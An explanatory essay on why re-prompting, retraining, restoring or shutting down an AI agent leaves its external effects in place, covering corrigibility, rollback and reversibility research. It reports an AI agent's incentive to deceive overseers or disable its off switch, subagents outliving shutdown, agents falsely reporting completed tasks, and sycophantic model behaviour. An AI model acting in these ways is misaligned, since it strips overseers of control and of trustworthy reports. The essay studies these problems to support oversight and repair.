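# Why retraining or re-prompting an AI agent does not undo what it has already done

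## An agent, its overseers and the state outside it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, or another learned policy, carries out a task over many steps by using tools. A tool is any function that turns the model's output into an effect outside the model, such as a web search, a file edit, an email or a payment. Companies run agents that write software, answer customers and handle purchasing. When an agent does something wrong, its overseers (the people in charge of it) can give it new instructions, retrain it, go back to an earlier version or switch it off. These changes affect what the agent does next, but they don't undo what it has already done. A contract it signed last week still stands, and a customer record it overwrote keeps the wrong values until somebody restores the old ones.

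Much of the theoretical work on controlling AI systems concerns corrigibility, which is whether an agent will accept changes such as retraining or re-prompting. Cleaning up what the agent has already done is a separate task, and often other people have to do it. Understanding why the tasks are separate requires knowing what an agent consists of and where it ends.

### The parts of an agent

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, represents an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness, all the software around the model that lets it act. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, makes the same division, separating the model's weights from the fixed code and text.

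The model itself keeps nothing between calls. *Phronix* (2026) describes the loop that makes up for this. At each step the harness chooses which instructions and memories to fit into a limited space, adds a description of the available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns a request to use a tool. The harness checks permissions, runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. Ten days of apparently continuous work is therefore a long series of separate calls, each starting from whatever text the harness supplies.

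A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any given text. The prompt is the standing instruction that the harness places in front of every call. It is often an ordinary text file, and Liu (2026) points out in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* that an institution can change how its agent behaves by editing that file, with no retraining.

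The working context is everything the model reads at one step: the prompt, the task, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. It disappears when the model call ends, so the harness must rebuild it for the next one. Stored memory is what the agent carries across sessions, such as a user's preferences, a list of unfinished tasks, or lessons from earlier attempts. Tools connect the agent's other parts to the world. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, lists writing to databases, controlling devices and performing transactions as typical uses.

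Until the tool runs, a model that outputs a request to pay an invoice has produced only text. As Guo and colleagues note, a proposed action is not yet an executed one, and the harness can still reject the request or hold it for a person to approve. Once the harness sends the request, the money moves in a bank's systems, and neither the model nor the harness can control it any longer.

### External state

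External state is everything outside the agent that its actions can change, including files, databases, contracts, published pages and other people's beliefs. Liu calls most of this the "environment" and keeps it separate from the harness. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts the environment as one of four layers that shape an agent's behaviour, alongside the model, the harness and the tools. The two descriptions are compatible, since an agent's behaviour depends on its environment, but overseers do not change that environment just by changing the model or the harness.

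Some data is hard to classify as part of the agent or external to it. An agent's stored memory and a company's customer database may be on the same disk, and the agent may write to both with the same tool. The useful test is whether anyone or anything else relies on the data. A note that only the agent will read is part of the agent, while a database row that the billing software reads every night is external, as is a workspace that several agents or people share.

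External state often belongs to someone else. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, uses the term "external commitments" for things like an issued payment, a sent message or a record created in another organisation's system. It treats these as consequences an agent must keep track of, because the agent often cannot literally undo them. Of the 435 works coded in the survey, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. That count includes rollback of an agent's own memory, so fewer still deal with effects in the outside world.

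A chatbot mostly avoids this problem. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call a chatbot's failure informational and an agent's failure operational. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user can notice the mistake and discard the text, and nothing else has changed. If an agent acts on the same mistake, the record stays deleted or the form stays submitted after the conversation ends. They cite a failure catalogued by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" a specific record and the agent deletes the whole database table. A chatbot that misread the request the same way would have printed a bad command, which someone would still have had to run.

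Chatbots can also change external state, since people act on their bad advice and a false belief in a reader's head is itself external state. But a person stands between a chatbot's answer and most of its effects, and has a chance to stop there. An agent's action can take effect before a human inspects it, if anyone ever does. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that agents work in sequences, so an unchecked assumption at step two becomes the basis for steps three and four. An early irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later. And the agent usually leaves no record of what it did not know when it acted, which makes it hard to find where things went wrong.

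### A purchasing agent's ten days

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer puts an agent in charge of purchasing for a new product. The agent can sign documents on the company's behalf, change the pricing software, edit the customer database and publish to the website. Over ten days it does the following.

| Day | Action | Where the effect sits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Signs a 12-month supply contract for $120,000 | With the supplier, and in the company's obligations |
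| 4 | Merges a commit (a recorded change to source code) that alters how prices are rounded | In the code repository, and in every price calculated since |
| 7 | Overwrites 3,000 customer records | In the customer database, and in any system that copies from it |
| 9 | Publishes a product page with a false safety claim | On the website, and in the minds of people who read it |

On day ten the overseers discover that the agent's instructions were wrong. Somebody had given it a file meant for a different product line, and the supplier, the rounding rule, the customer categories and the safety claim all came from that file. The agent followed its instructions accurately, every tool call succeeded, and every action was within its permissions.

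The four effects differ in how easily they can be reversed. The old version of the code is probably still in the repository, but nobody knows who read the product page. The contract involves another company, which may have started buying materials. IMDA singles out contracts and sales as changes that may be hard to reverse because they trigger further obligations.

### Four kinds of correction

The overseers' first thought on day ten will be to fix the agent. From here on, "correction" means any intervention on the agent itself, and "repair" means action on external state that removes or offsets an effect the agent caused. Overseers can choose from four kinds of correction, which differ in the parts of the agent they affect.

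Re-prompting changes the text the model reads but leaves its weights as they were. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) explains that revising the input is enough to redirect a model's behaviour. For the purchasing agent, re-prompting means replacing the wrong file with the right one.

Retraining changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples or feedback. It is slower and more expensive than editing a file, and it is better suited to faults in the model's general tendencies than to a mistake in one company's instructions.

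Restoring an earlier version of an agent replaces its weights, prompt, stored memory or all three with a checkpoint, a copy saved before the trouble began.

Shutdown stops an agent from acting, but other agents it has started may keep running. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, count a system as shut down only when its subagents have also stopped. Their model separates the agent's decision to obey a shutdown request from the shutdown itself, because an agent that had earlier created subagents it could not control might obey and still leave part of the system running.

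An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 involved three of the four. On April 25 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model try to please users in harmful ways, by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI first re-prompted the model. The blogger Willison (2025) reproduced an employee's announcement of the new system message and compared it with the old one, which had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. On April 28 OpenAI began to restore an earlier version of the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it then promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts.

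ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The company could change how the model answered them from then on, but it could not undo what they had already decided or done based on earlier conversations.

### Corrigibility

OpenAI's model did nothing to stop its developers from replacing it. Research on corrigibility is about whether a much more capable system would be as easy to replace. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function U, a numerical score over outcomes. If the programmers switch the agent off or give it a different function, U will probably end up lower. The agent therefore has an incentive to prevent both, for instance by deceiving the programmers or disabling the off switch. The incentive remains even if the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it some other goal.

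Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they set out four criteria as a minimum:

1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably helps with, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
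4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. Any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues aimed for an agent with no incentive to resist, not merely one that wanted to resist but couldn't. They doubted, for example, that penalties for deception would be enough, because an agent that still stood to gain from misleading its programmers would have a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

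Researchers still work with the idea. Carey and Everitt reported in 2023 that no algorithm yet satisfied all four criteria. Nayebi (2026) works from a separate list in the 2015 paper, which gives five formal requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The constitution that Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote for Anthropic's Claude models includes a related commitment, listing "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI" first among its aims.

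All four of the 2015 criteria concern the agent's conduct towards its overseers, and none covers effects the agent has already caused. The third covers repair, but only of the overseers' own safety equipment. The fourth comes closest to the outside world, because a subagent is something the agent has made, but it requires only that the subagent stay under control.

An agent that accepts shutdown at once and leaves a mess behind still meets all four criteria. A defender of the definition could answer that the list is explicitly a minimum, and that an agent which assists correction would surely help to clean up if asked. It might, but cleaning up would be a new task for a working agent, and the agent would need the means and competence to do it. Soares and colleagues recognized a difficulty here, and near the end of the paper they raise the case of an agent that receives a shutdown signal partway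 through constructing a building. Their main concern was whether programmers could keep the power to intervene at all, so it made sense to leave that case aside.

The purchasing agent does well by this standard. On day ten it accepts the new instruction file and conceals nothing about what it did. It has not interfered with its off switch or created other agents. But the supplier still holds a signed contract for $120,000, and the product page stays online with its false safety claim until someone takes it down.

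## What each kind of correction changes and what it leaves in place

On day ten, the manufacturer's overseers can apply any of the four corrections to the purchasing agent. For each one, the table lists what the overseers supply, what changes and what stays the same.

| Correction | What goes in | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-prompting | New instruction text | What the model reads at its next call | Weights, stored memory, external state |
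| Retraining | Examples or feedback | Weights | Prompt, stored memory, external state |
| Restoring an earlier version | A checkpoint | The parts of the agent that the checkpoint covers | The rest of the agent, external state |
| Shutdown | A stop command | The agent makes no more model calls | Saved files, anything the agent has set running elsewhere, external state |

The last column lists external state in every row. Its other entries also matter, because a correction can easily miss part of the agent itself.

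Re-prompting the purchasing agent with the right file does not remove any note it saved in memory based on the wrong one, so its next model call may include both the right file and the wrong note. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a Claude model to annotate each run. In 34 of the runs, the system responded to the problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the faulty information. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the error came back in another form.

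Retraining changes the model but not the files it is given. A model retrained to be more careful about safety claims will still receive the wrong file at its next call unless somebody also replaces the file.

What a rewind restores depends on the product. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, lets developers rewind a session to an earlier request. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, this restores the session's data but not data saved for the user or the whole application, and developers must restore external systems themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a user rewind the conversation, the code or both. It does not track file changes made by shell commands, so rewinding does not undo them, and it usually leaves a subagent's edits in place too. If the user rewinds only the conversation, later edits stay on the disk but the agent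 has no record of them.

A restore can also miss data that nobody sees. Model servers keep a cache of intermediate calculations so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text on each call. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a cache left over from an abandoned attempt changed a decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed all of them.

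### The limit set by the current state

Better engineering could fix all of these faults. But even a correction that reaches every part of the agent has a limit, which we can state precisely with a little notation.

An agent's policy π is the rule that selects its next action from what it has observed so far. A correction at time t replaces π with a new policy π′, which for shutdown is the policy of doing nothing. The new policy has to start from the current state of the world, W_t, which the old policy helped to produce.

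Now suppose that a utility function U scores the final outcome. Let V*(w) be the best expected score that the agent and the people around it could achieve from state w, using every action open to them, including repairs. Let V(π′, w) be the expected score from w when the agent follows π′. Then for every possible π′:

V(π′, W_t) ≤ V*(W_t)

Better training can bring the left side closer to the right side, but it can't raise the right side, which depends only on the state the new policy inherits. The old agent's actions could lower the right side. By definition, V*(w) is the expected value of continuing after the best available action, so any other action leaves the same or a lower expected value, and no later policy can recover the difference in expectation.

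Suppose the purchasing agent's cheapest way out of the supply contract is a $15,000 cancellation fee. A perfect agent installed on day ten will then finish at least $15,000 worse off than a perfect agent installed on day one. If the supplier would cancel for free and nothing else had changed, there would be no gap. Luck can still help, for example if the supplier goes out of business and the contract lapses, but the overseers can't cause that by choosing a better π′.

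### The cost of late discovery

Overseers can limit the damage by correcting the agent sooner. Suppose an agent takes r actions a day that affect the outside world, a share q of them are wrong, and L days pass before anyone notices. When correction begins, the agent has made r × q × L errors. With 40 actions a day, 5% of them wrong and ten days to discovery, that is 40 × 0.05 × 10 = 20 errors. A perfect correction on day ten reduces q to zero but leaves those 20 errors in place.

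Discovering the problem after five days would have halved the count to 10 and given each error less time to spread. Over ten days, the average error stands for about five days before someone finds it, so the total exposure is about 20 × 5 = 100 error-days. In general, exposure is r × q × L² / 2, so doubling the delay doubles the number of errors but quadruples the exposure. This matters most for effects that other systems pick up, such as a wrong customer record that the billing software reads every night.

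Delay can also remove the means of repair. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's saved file copies about 30 days after it last saved one, so if nobody notices an error for six weeks, the copies needed to reverse it may be gone.

The formula assumes that unrelated errors occur at a steady rate. The purchasing agent's errors all came from one file, and q was close to 1 for actions that depended on that file. In real cases, too, one early fault often causes many later ones. In the runs that Wang and colleagues could measure, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and its symptom appeared after another two-thirds of the run. In 72% of all the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. These runs were mostly question answering and programming in closed test environments, and in 92 of the 95 no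 action touched a shared or outside system. They are evidence that errors tend to be discovered late, but they don't show how much damage the delay does.

Overseers can't rely on the agent to report its own errors. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 simulated episodes in which agents published posts, charged cards, sent emails and deployed software over an unreliable network. In 90% of the episodes where an agent accidentally performed an action twice, it reported that it had completed the task.

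### The output commit problem

Engineers who build distributed systems, in which computers work together by exchanging messages, had to deal with effects that stay in place long before AI agents existed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes how such systems recover from crashes. Each process (a running program) periodically saves checkpoints, and after a failure it restarts from one of them.

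Messages between processes make rollback harder. Suppose that process A sends a message to process B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before it sent the message. B has received a message that A's restored state has no record of sending. Elnozahy and colleagues call this an inconsistent state, because it could never arise in a correct, failure-free run. To fix it, the system must roll B back too. That may force a third process to roll back, and in the worst case the whole system returns to its starting point. This can discard a lot of completed work, but it restores consistency as long as every process belongs to the system.

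Rolling back a system doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. A printer can't unprint a character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has given a customer. So before a system sends any output, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sent that output, whatever fails later. Engineers call this the output commit problem. Solving it ensures that the bank's computer still has a record of the payment after a crash, although it doesn't bring the money back.

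Restoring an agent to correct it conflicts with this rule. Crash recovery tries to return a system to its state just before the failure, whereas overseers who restore the purchasing agent to day one want to discard what came after, and that includes the state from which the agent signed the contract. The overseers can't roll back the supplier, so it still holds a signed copy while the agent has no record of the contract. This is the inconsistent state that Elnozahy and colleagues describe.

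### Repeated actions after a restore

An agent with no record of a payment may make it again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, reproduced this failure with a simulated bank. It works as follows:

1. The agent makes up a unique reference number and transfers $500.
2. A later step crashes the agent, and the harness restores it to a checkpoint saved before the transfer.
3. The agent has no record of the transfer, so it makes the transfer again, this time with a new reference number.
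4. The bank checks for duplicates by comparing reference numbers. It finds no match and sends another $500.

The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The experiment was small, used one model, and placed the checkpoint at the worst possible point, just before the payment. The cause is more general, though. Duplicate checks were designed for ordinary programs, which send the same request when they retry, but a language model writes a new request each time. Zheng and colleagues note that the wording can vary even when the randomness setting is zero, because of rounding differences in the chips that run the model.

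The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service will carry out that request only once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives one way to build it:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash function turns its input into a short code, and almost any change in the input produces a different code. The payload is the content of the request, so the key changes if the restored agent words the payment note differently. The timestamp bucket is the block of time in which the request falls. An agent restored days later will usually send its request in a later block, which gives even an identical request a new key.

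In one set of Li's tests, every tool accepted keys and the first request was still on its way when the agent retried. None of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, but both retries with a new key did. Unlike a restored agent, these agents still had the first attempt in their context, so they had a key to reuse, and a timeout had warned them of a problem. When a request had gone through but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes.

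Making a model reproduce its outputs exactly would not solve the whole problem, because the software around it can also repeat actions. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks without a language model. CrewAI reran completed steps after a restore, although its documentation said it would not. LangGraph avoided repeats after an ordinary pause but not after a crash.

A safer restore returns the agent to its earlier state and gives it a record of what it did afterwards. ADK keeps the undone requests in a log but leaves them out of what it sends to the model, which, according to ADK's documentation, "effectively forgets" them. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the earlier context and adds notes on the abandoned attempt. For the purchasing agent, such a note would need to include the existence of the supply contract and an instruction not to sign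 another.

The record won't help if the original fault is still there. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop was at fault, and the restored agent would have followed it again. If the overseers restore the purchasing agent to day one but forget to replace the file, the agent will probably agree to a second contract.

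### Knight Capital, August 2012

Going back to an earlier version can also fail because the world has changed since that version last ran. On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The router was conventional software, not AI, but Knight's staff tried a correction that an agent's overseers might well try. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the incident in a settlement order, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

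According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. All eight still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag therefore started the new code on the seven updated servers but started Power Peg on the eighth.

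Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the old code. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

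Meanwhile, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now triggered Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that this made the problem worse, though its order doesn't separate trades made before the change from those made after.

Power Peg had sat harmlessly on the servers for years because nothing had switched it on. By August 1, the incoming orders were different. In the notation used earlier, Knight brought back an old policy in a new W_t. An agent's overseers run the same risk when they restore a version that predates a change to a database or tool, so they should test the old version on current inputs before relying on it.

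Stopping the router did not remove the positions that caused Knight's loss. The trading also gave some other traders worse prices than they would have got otherwise, and some better ones. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the volume.

Knight could have found the fault before any of this happened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had acted on them when the market opened at 9:30.

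### What keeps running after shutdown

Work that an agent has already passed to other systems can continue even after shutdown, which looks like the most complete correction because an agent that makes no model calls can't choose new actions.

A request may still be on its way when the agent stops. Li simulated requests that took effect between 40 seconds and two hours after the agent sent them. Overseers who look at the bank's records just after shutdown might find no payment, send a replacement, and end up paying twice. Li proved that checking the records can't rule this out unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take.

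Scheduled jobs can last much longer. An agent can set up a script to run every Monday through an operating system or a cloud service, and it will run whether or not the agent still exists. If the purchasing agent had set up a weekly reorder, the orders would keep going out after day ten. Ding and colleagues point out that the permission behind a scheduled action may have lapsed by the time the action runs. They found almost no research that tests whether agents handle this correctly.

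Subagents, to which an agent has delegated work, are another gap, which is why Carey and Everitt don't count a system as shut down until its subagents have stopped. Stopping them all requires a list of them. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software that runs and supervises agents, that records every agent's subagents as part of its state. A subagent can receive only permissions that its parent has. This helps with subagents inside the runtime, but if an agent has passed a task to another company's system, the runtime can't stop that work.

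Credentials also remain valid. A service normally accepts an access token, a string of characters that serves as proof of permission, until the token expires or somebody revokes it. Any script or subagent with a copy can use it in the meantime. Ding and colleagues found that the research they surveyed usually treats credentials as fixed settings, and that almost none of it covers retiring a token once the permission behind it has lapsed. Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission that the overseers have since withdrawn. Zhang's runtime prevents this by letting later revocations override whatever the checkpoint contains.

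To stop everything, the overseers have to cancel the scheduled jobs, stop the subagents, revoke the credentials and wait for outstanding requests to finish. Most of this happens in systems other than the agent. Zhang's runtime covers several of these steps, but Zhang does not claim that it can roll back irreversible effects outside the runtime.

### What correction still prevents

Someone who works on corrigibility could reply that this understates the value of correction, because its purpose is to stop further errors, not to change the past. The agent in the earlier example makes two errors a day, so without correction it would make 20 more in the next ten days and 730 in a year. If it could resist correction, L would keep growing after the overseers had discovered the problem.

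The reply is right that correction normally has to come before repair. If staff restore the 3,000 customer records while the agent is still working from the wrong file, the agent may overwrite them again the next day.

In an emergency, shutdown has an advantage over re-prompting, retraining and restoring because it needs no diagnosis, although it can leave a task half done. The other three depend on somebody working out what went wrong, and the errors continue in the meantime. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market, and they had no procedure for halting it when it behaved abnormally. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

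Overseers should copy the agent's logs and stored memory before restoring an earlier version. These records may be the only full list of what the agent did, and the people who carry out the repair will need it.

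## What makes an effect reversible, compensable or irreversible

After the overseers correct the purchasing agent, they still have to deal with what it did, and their options depend on the kind of effect. An effect is reversible if some available action restores the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if no available action can do that, but one can offset the effect to an acceptable degree, with some effort or loss. This is called a compensating action, and a refund for a wrong charge is an example. An effect is irreversible if no available action can either restore the earlier state or acceptably offset the effect.

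The first definition comes from research on automated planning, where an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before it, as *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains. To use this definition, overseers need a way to tell whether such a sequence exists.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

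1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. Suppose an agent overwrites the only copy of a private spreadsheet. It has permission to edit the file and nobody else has opened it, but the old values are gone.

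Suppose an agent removes its own administrator rights on a company's cloud account. The account's log lists the rights the agent had, and no outsider has noticed the change, but the agent can't give those rights back to itself. Another administrator could restore them in a minute. Waghmare and Sufi judge authority from the position of whoever is acting, so an effect that the agent can't reverse may be easy for its overseers to reverse.

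The third condition fails if an agent posts a confidential price list on a public website and deletes it an hour later. The deletion restores the website, but a competitor may have a copy. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe a similar failure, which they call phantom compensation, in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. A company sends an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal succeeds but does not undo the supplier's actions.

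If a condition fails, exact restoration is impossible, but compensation may still be possible. Some of the harm can remain even after compensation. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent cancels a trip after buying a non-refundable ticket, and the money is lost. Residual loss is the loss that remains after every available reversal and compensation.

### Beliefs, world state and four classes of action

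*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies users who change their instructions while an agent is working. It describes the agent's state at time t as a pair (E_t, W_t). E_t is the agent's epistemic state (its context, beliefs and accumulated information), and W_t is the state of the world after the agent's actions. Overseers can always roll back E_t by cutting text from the agent's context, but they can roll back W_t only in part. In practice, even rolling back E_t takes some care, because saved notes and caches can survive a restore.

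Zhai and colleagues then sort actions into four classes by their effect on W_t.

| Class | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | Does not change the world | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible (R) | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable (K) | No exact inverse, but a second action leaves the world in an acceptable state | Sending an email, booking a ticket |
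| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Settling a payment, deleting unique data without a backup |

"Idempotent" is a confusing name for the first class, and "read-only" would be clearer. Engineers normally call an action idempotent if it has the same result whether it happens once or twice. An idempotency key gives a payment this property. Deleting a file is also idempotent in this sense, but it may be irreversible.

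The reversibility ratio of a task T is the share of its tools that are read-only or reversible:

ρ(T) = (number of tools in class I or R) / (number of all tools for T)

Suppose the purchasing agent has eight tools. Five only read, one edits the code repository, one signs contracts and one publishes pages. Its ratio ρ is 6/8 = 0.75. Zhai and colleagues infer that an agent taking n steps should expect at least (1 − ρ) × n of them to be compensable or irreversible, or 10 steps out of 40 for this agent. But this only follows if the agent uses each tool about equally often. The ratio describes the agent's set of tools and is a poor forecast of how the agent will use them. The purchasing agent might run 38 searches, sign one contract and publish one page, in which case only two of its 40 steps would be compensable or irreversible.

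When a new instruction arrives after step n, the agent has to choose an earlier step k to return to and a set c of compensating actions to carry out. The adaptation cost is the cost of those actions plus the value of the discarded work:

AdaptCost = C_comp(c) + C_waste(steps k + 1 to n)

If cancelling the supply contract costs $15,000 and the company has to throw away $2,000 worth of planning that relied on it, the adaptation cost is $17,000.

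### The irreversibility cost principle

Zhai and colleagues' main theoretical result gives the cost of each past action that conflicts with a new instruction:

- A read-only action costs nothing, because there is nothing to undo.
- A reversible action costs as much as its inverse, which is usually little.
- A compensable action has a compensation cost above zero, and no algorithm can avoid it.
- An irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new instruction in full.

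They call this the irreversibility cost principle, and they note that its proof "follows directly from the definitions". If an irreversible action is one that nothing can compensate, then no planner can compensate it, however good. The principle can't be used to determine which class a real action belongs to. It is also slightly too strong, because class X includes actions whose compensation is possible but too expensive, and an agent could still satisfy the instruction by paying for it.

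Even so, the principle helps developers decide where to put their effort. A better model can't unsend an email, but if a supplier adds a cancellation function to its ordering system, a wrong order becomes compensable for every agent that uses the system. Zhai and colleagues recommend such changes, along with tools that are reversible by default and workflows that leave irreversible steps until late.

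The principle also shows how much each kind of mistake lowers the limit V*(W_t), the best expected score that anyone can still achieve from the current state. A reversible mistake lowers it by at most the score lost in carrying out the inverse action, as long as someone finds the mistake before it has further effects. A compensable mistake lowers it by the score lost in compensating, plus any residual loss. An irreversible mistake lowers it by the whole loss.

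### The StreamBench experiment

Zhai and colleagues built an algorithm on this basis, which they call the Revision Absorber. When the user changes an instruction, it works as follows:

1. It goes through the agent's past actions in order and asks a language model whether each compensable or irreversible one conflicts with the new instruction.
2. At the first conflict it stops, and it chooses the step just before that action as the point to return to.
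3. It undoes or compensates every action after that point, where it can.
4. It cuts the agent's context back to that point, and the agent plans the rest of the task from there.

The tests used StreamBench, a set of three simulated office tasks with 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. The test software changed the instruction immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, always in a way that contradicted that action. For example, after the agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. In the main test of 1,008 runs, the agent used DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, and a separate copy of the model scored the results from 1 to 5.

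| Method | Quality | Steps wasted per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the final instruction from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Compensate everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Continue with the new instruction, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the Absorber, and the difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance. Much of that ratio comes from the experiment's design, because the contradicted action had only just happened and going back to the step before it discards about one step.

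In a separate test, Zhai and colleagues used a scripted stand-in for the model and varied when the new instruction arrived. With the standard timing, a restart wasted about 11 times as many steps as the Absorber. When the instruction came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, a restart wasted less than four times as many (7.67 against 2.10), and quality was nearly the same for every method, between 2.89 and 3.11. The purchasing agent's overseers, who find the wrong file on day ten, are much closer to this late case.

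The comparison with an agent that knew the final instruction from the start is better evidence for the principle. When every tool was read-only or reversible, the Absorber scored 0.19 points below that agent. When some tools were compensable or irreversible, it scored between 0.44 and 0.77 points below, although the gap didn't grow steadily as the ratio fell. Zhai and colleagues simulated the tools and assigned their classes in advance, so StreamBench doesn't test whether anyone can classify real tools correctly.

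### Why the same call can change class

Real tools are harder to classify because the same call can be reversible on one occasion and irreversible on another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a formatted editor did not come back in any of the three browsers.

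A backup made beforehand can change the class of a call that overwrites data from irreversible to reversible. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, the agent's operators must confirm that the backup exists before the call runs, and if the backup fails, the call keeps its original class. A backup protects only what it contains, so restoring a file does not reverse a payment that editing the file triggered.

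Effects usually become harder to reverse over time. Saved copies expire, as Claude Code's do after about 30 days, and an order may be free to cancel only until it ships. Other people also build on the changed state. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an old copy of a file erased edits that a colleague had made since. Because conditions change, Kang and colleagues mark some actions as reversible only within a stated bound, and their software checks the bound against the current state before it allows the call.

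Whether an effect can be reversed also depends on who can see it, and an agent can reveal information to outsiders even when it only reads. Requesting a web page does not change the page, but the address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats web requests as irreversible once an agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded attacks on agents and could identify the harmful action in 29 of them. Their software would have stopped to ask for approval in all 29, while a simpler rule that checked only writes would have done so in 18. Catching the other 11 depended on treating web requests as possible leaks.

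A sequence of actions is harder to reverse than most of its parts. Kang and colleagues give each undo step u a score φ(u) from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible), and they score the whole undo sequence π by its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

Ten reversible edits and one irreversible deletion therefore score 0 together. This scoring works well for deciding whether to let a sequence start. It is less useful for estimating damage, because two steps that each score 0.9 also score 0.9 together, even though their losses add up.

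### How consistently people and models classify actions

Researchers disagree even about how to classify sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call an email to an outsider irreversible, because nobody can take back what the recipient has learned. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) agree with Waghmare and Sufi. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, they classify tools by consequence rather than mechanism, so sending an email counts as destructive even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. The disagreement is about whether a correction makes up for the original email, which depends on what the email said. A correction is usually enough for a wrong meeting time but not for a leaked medical record.

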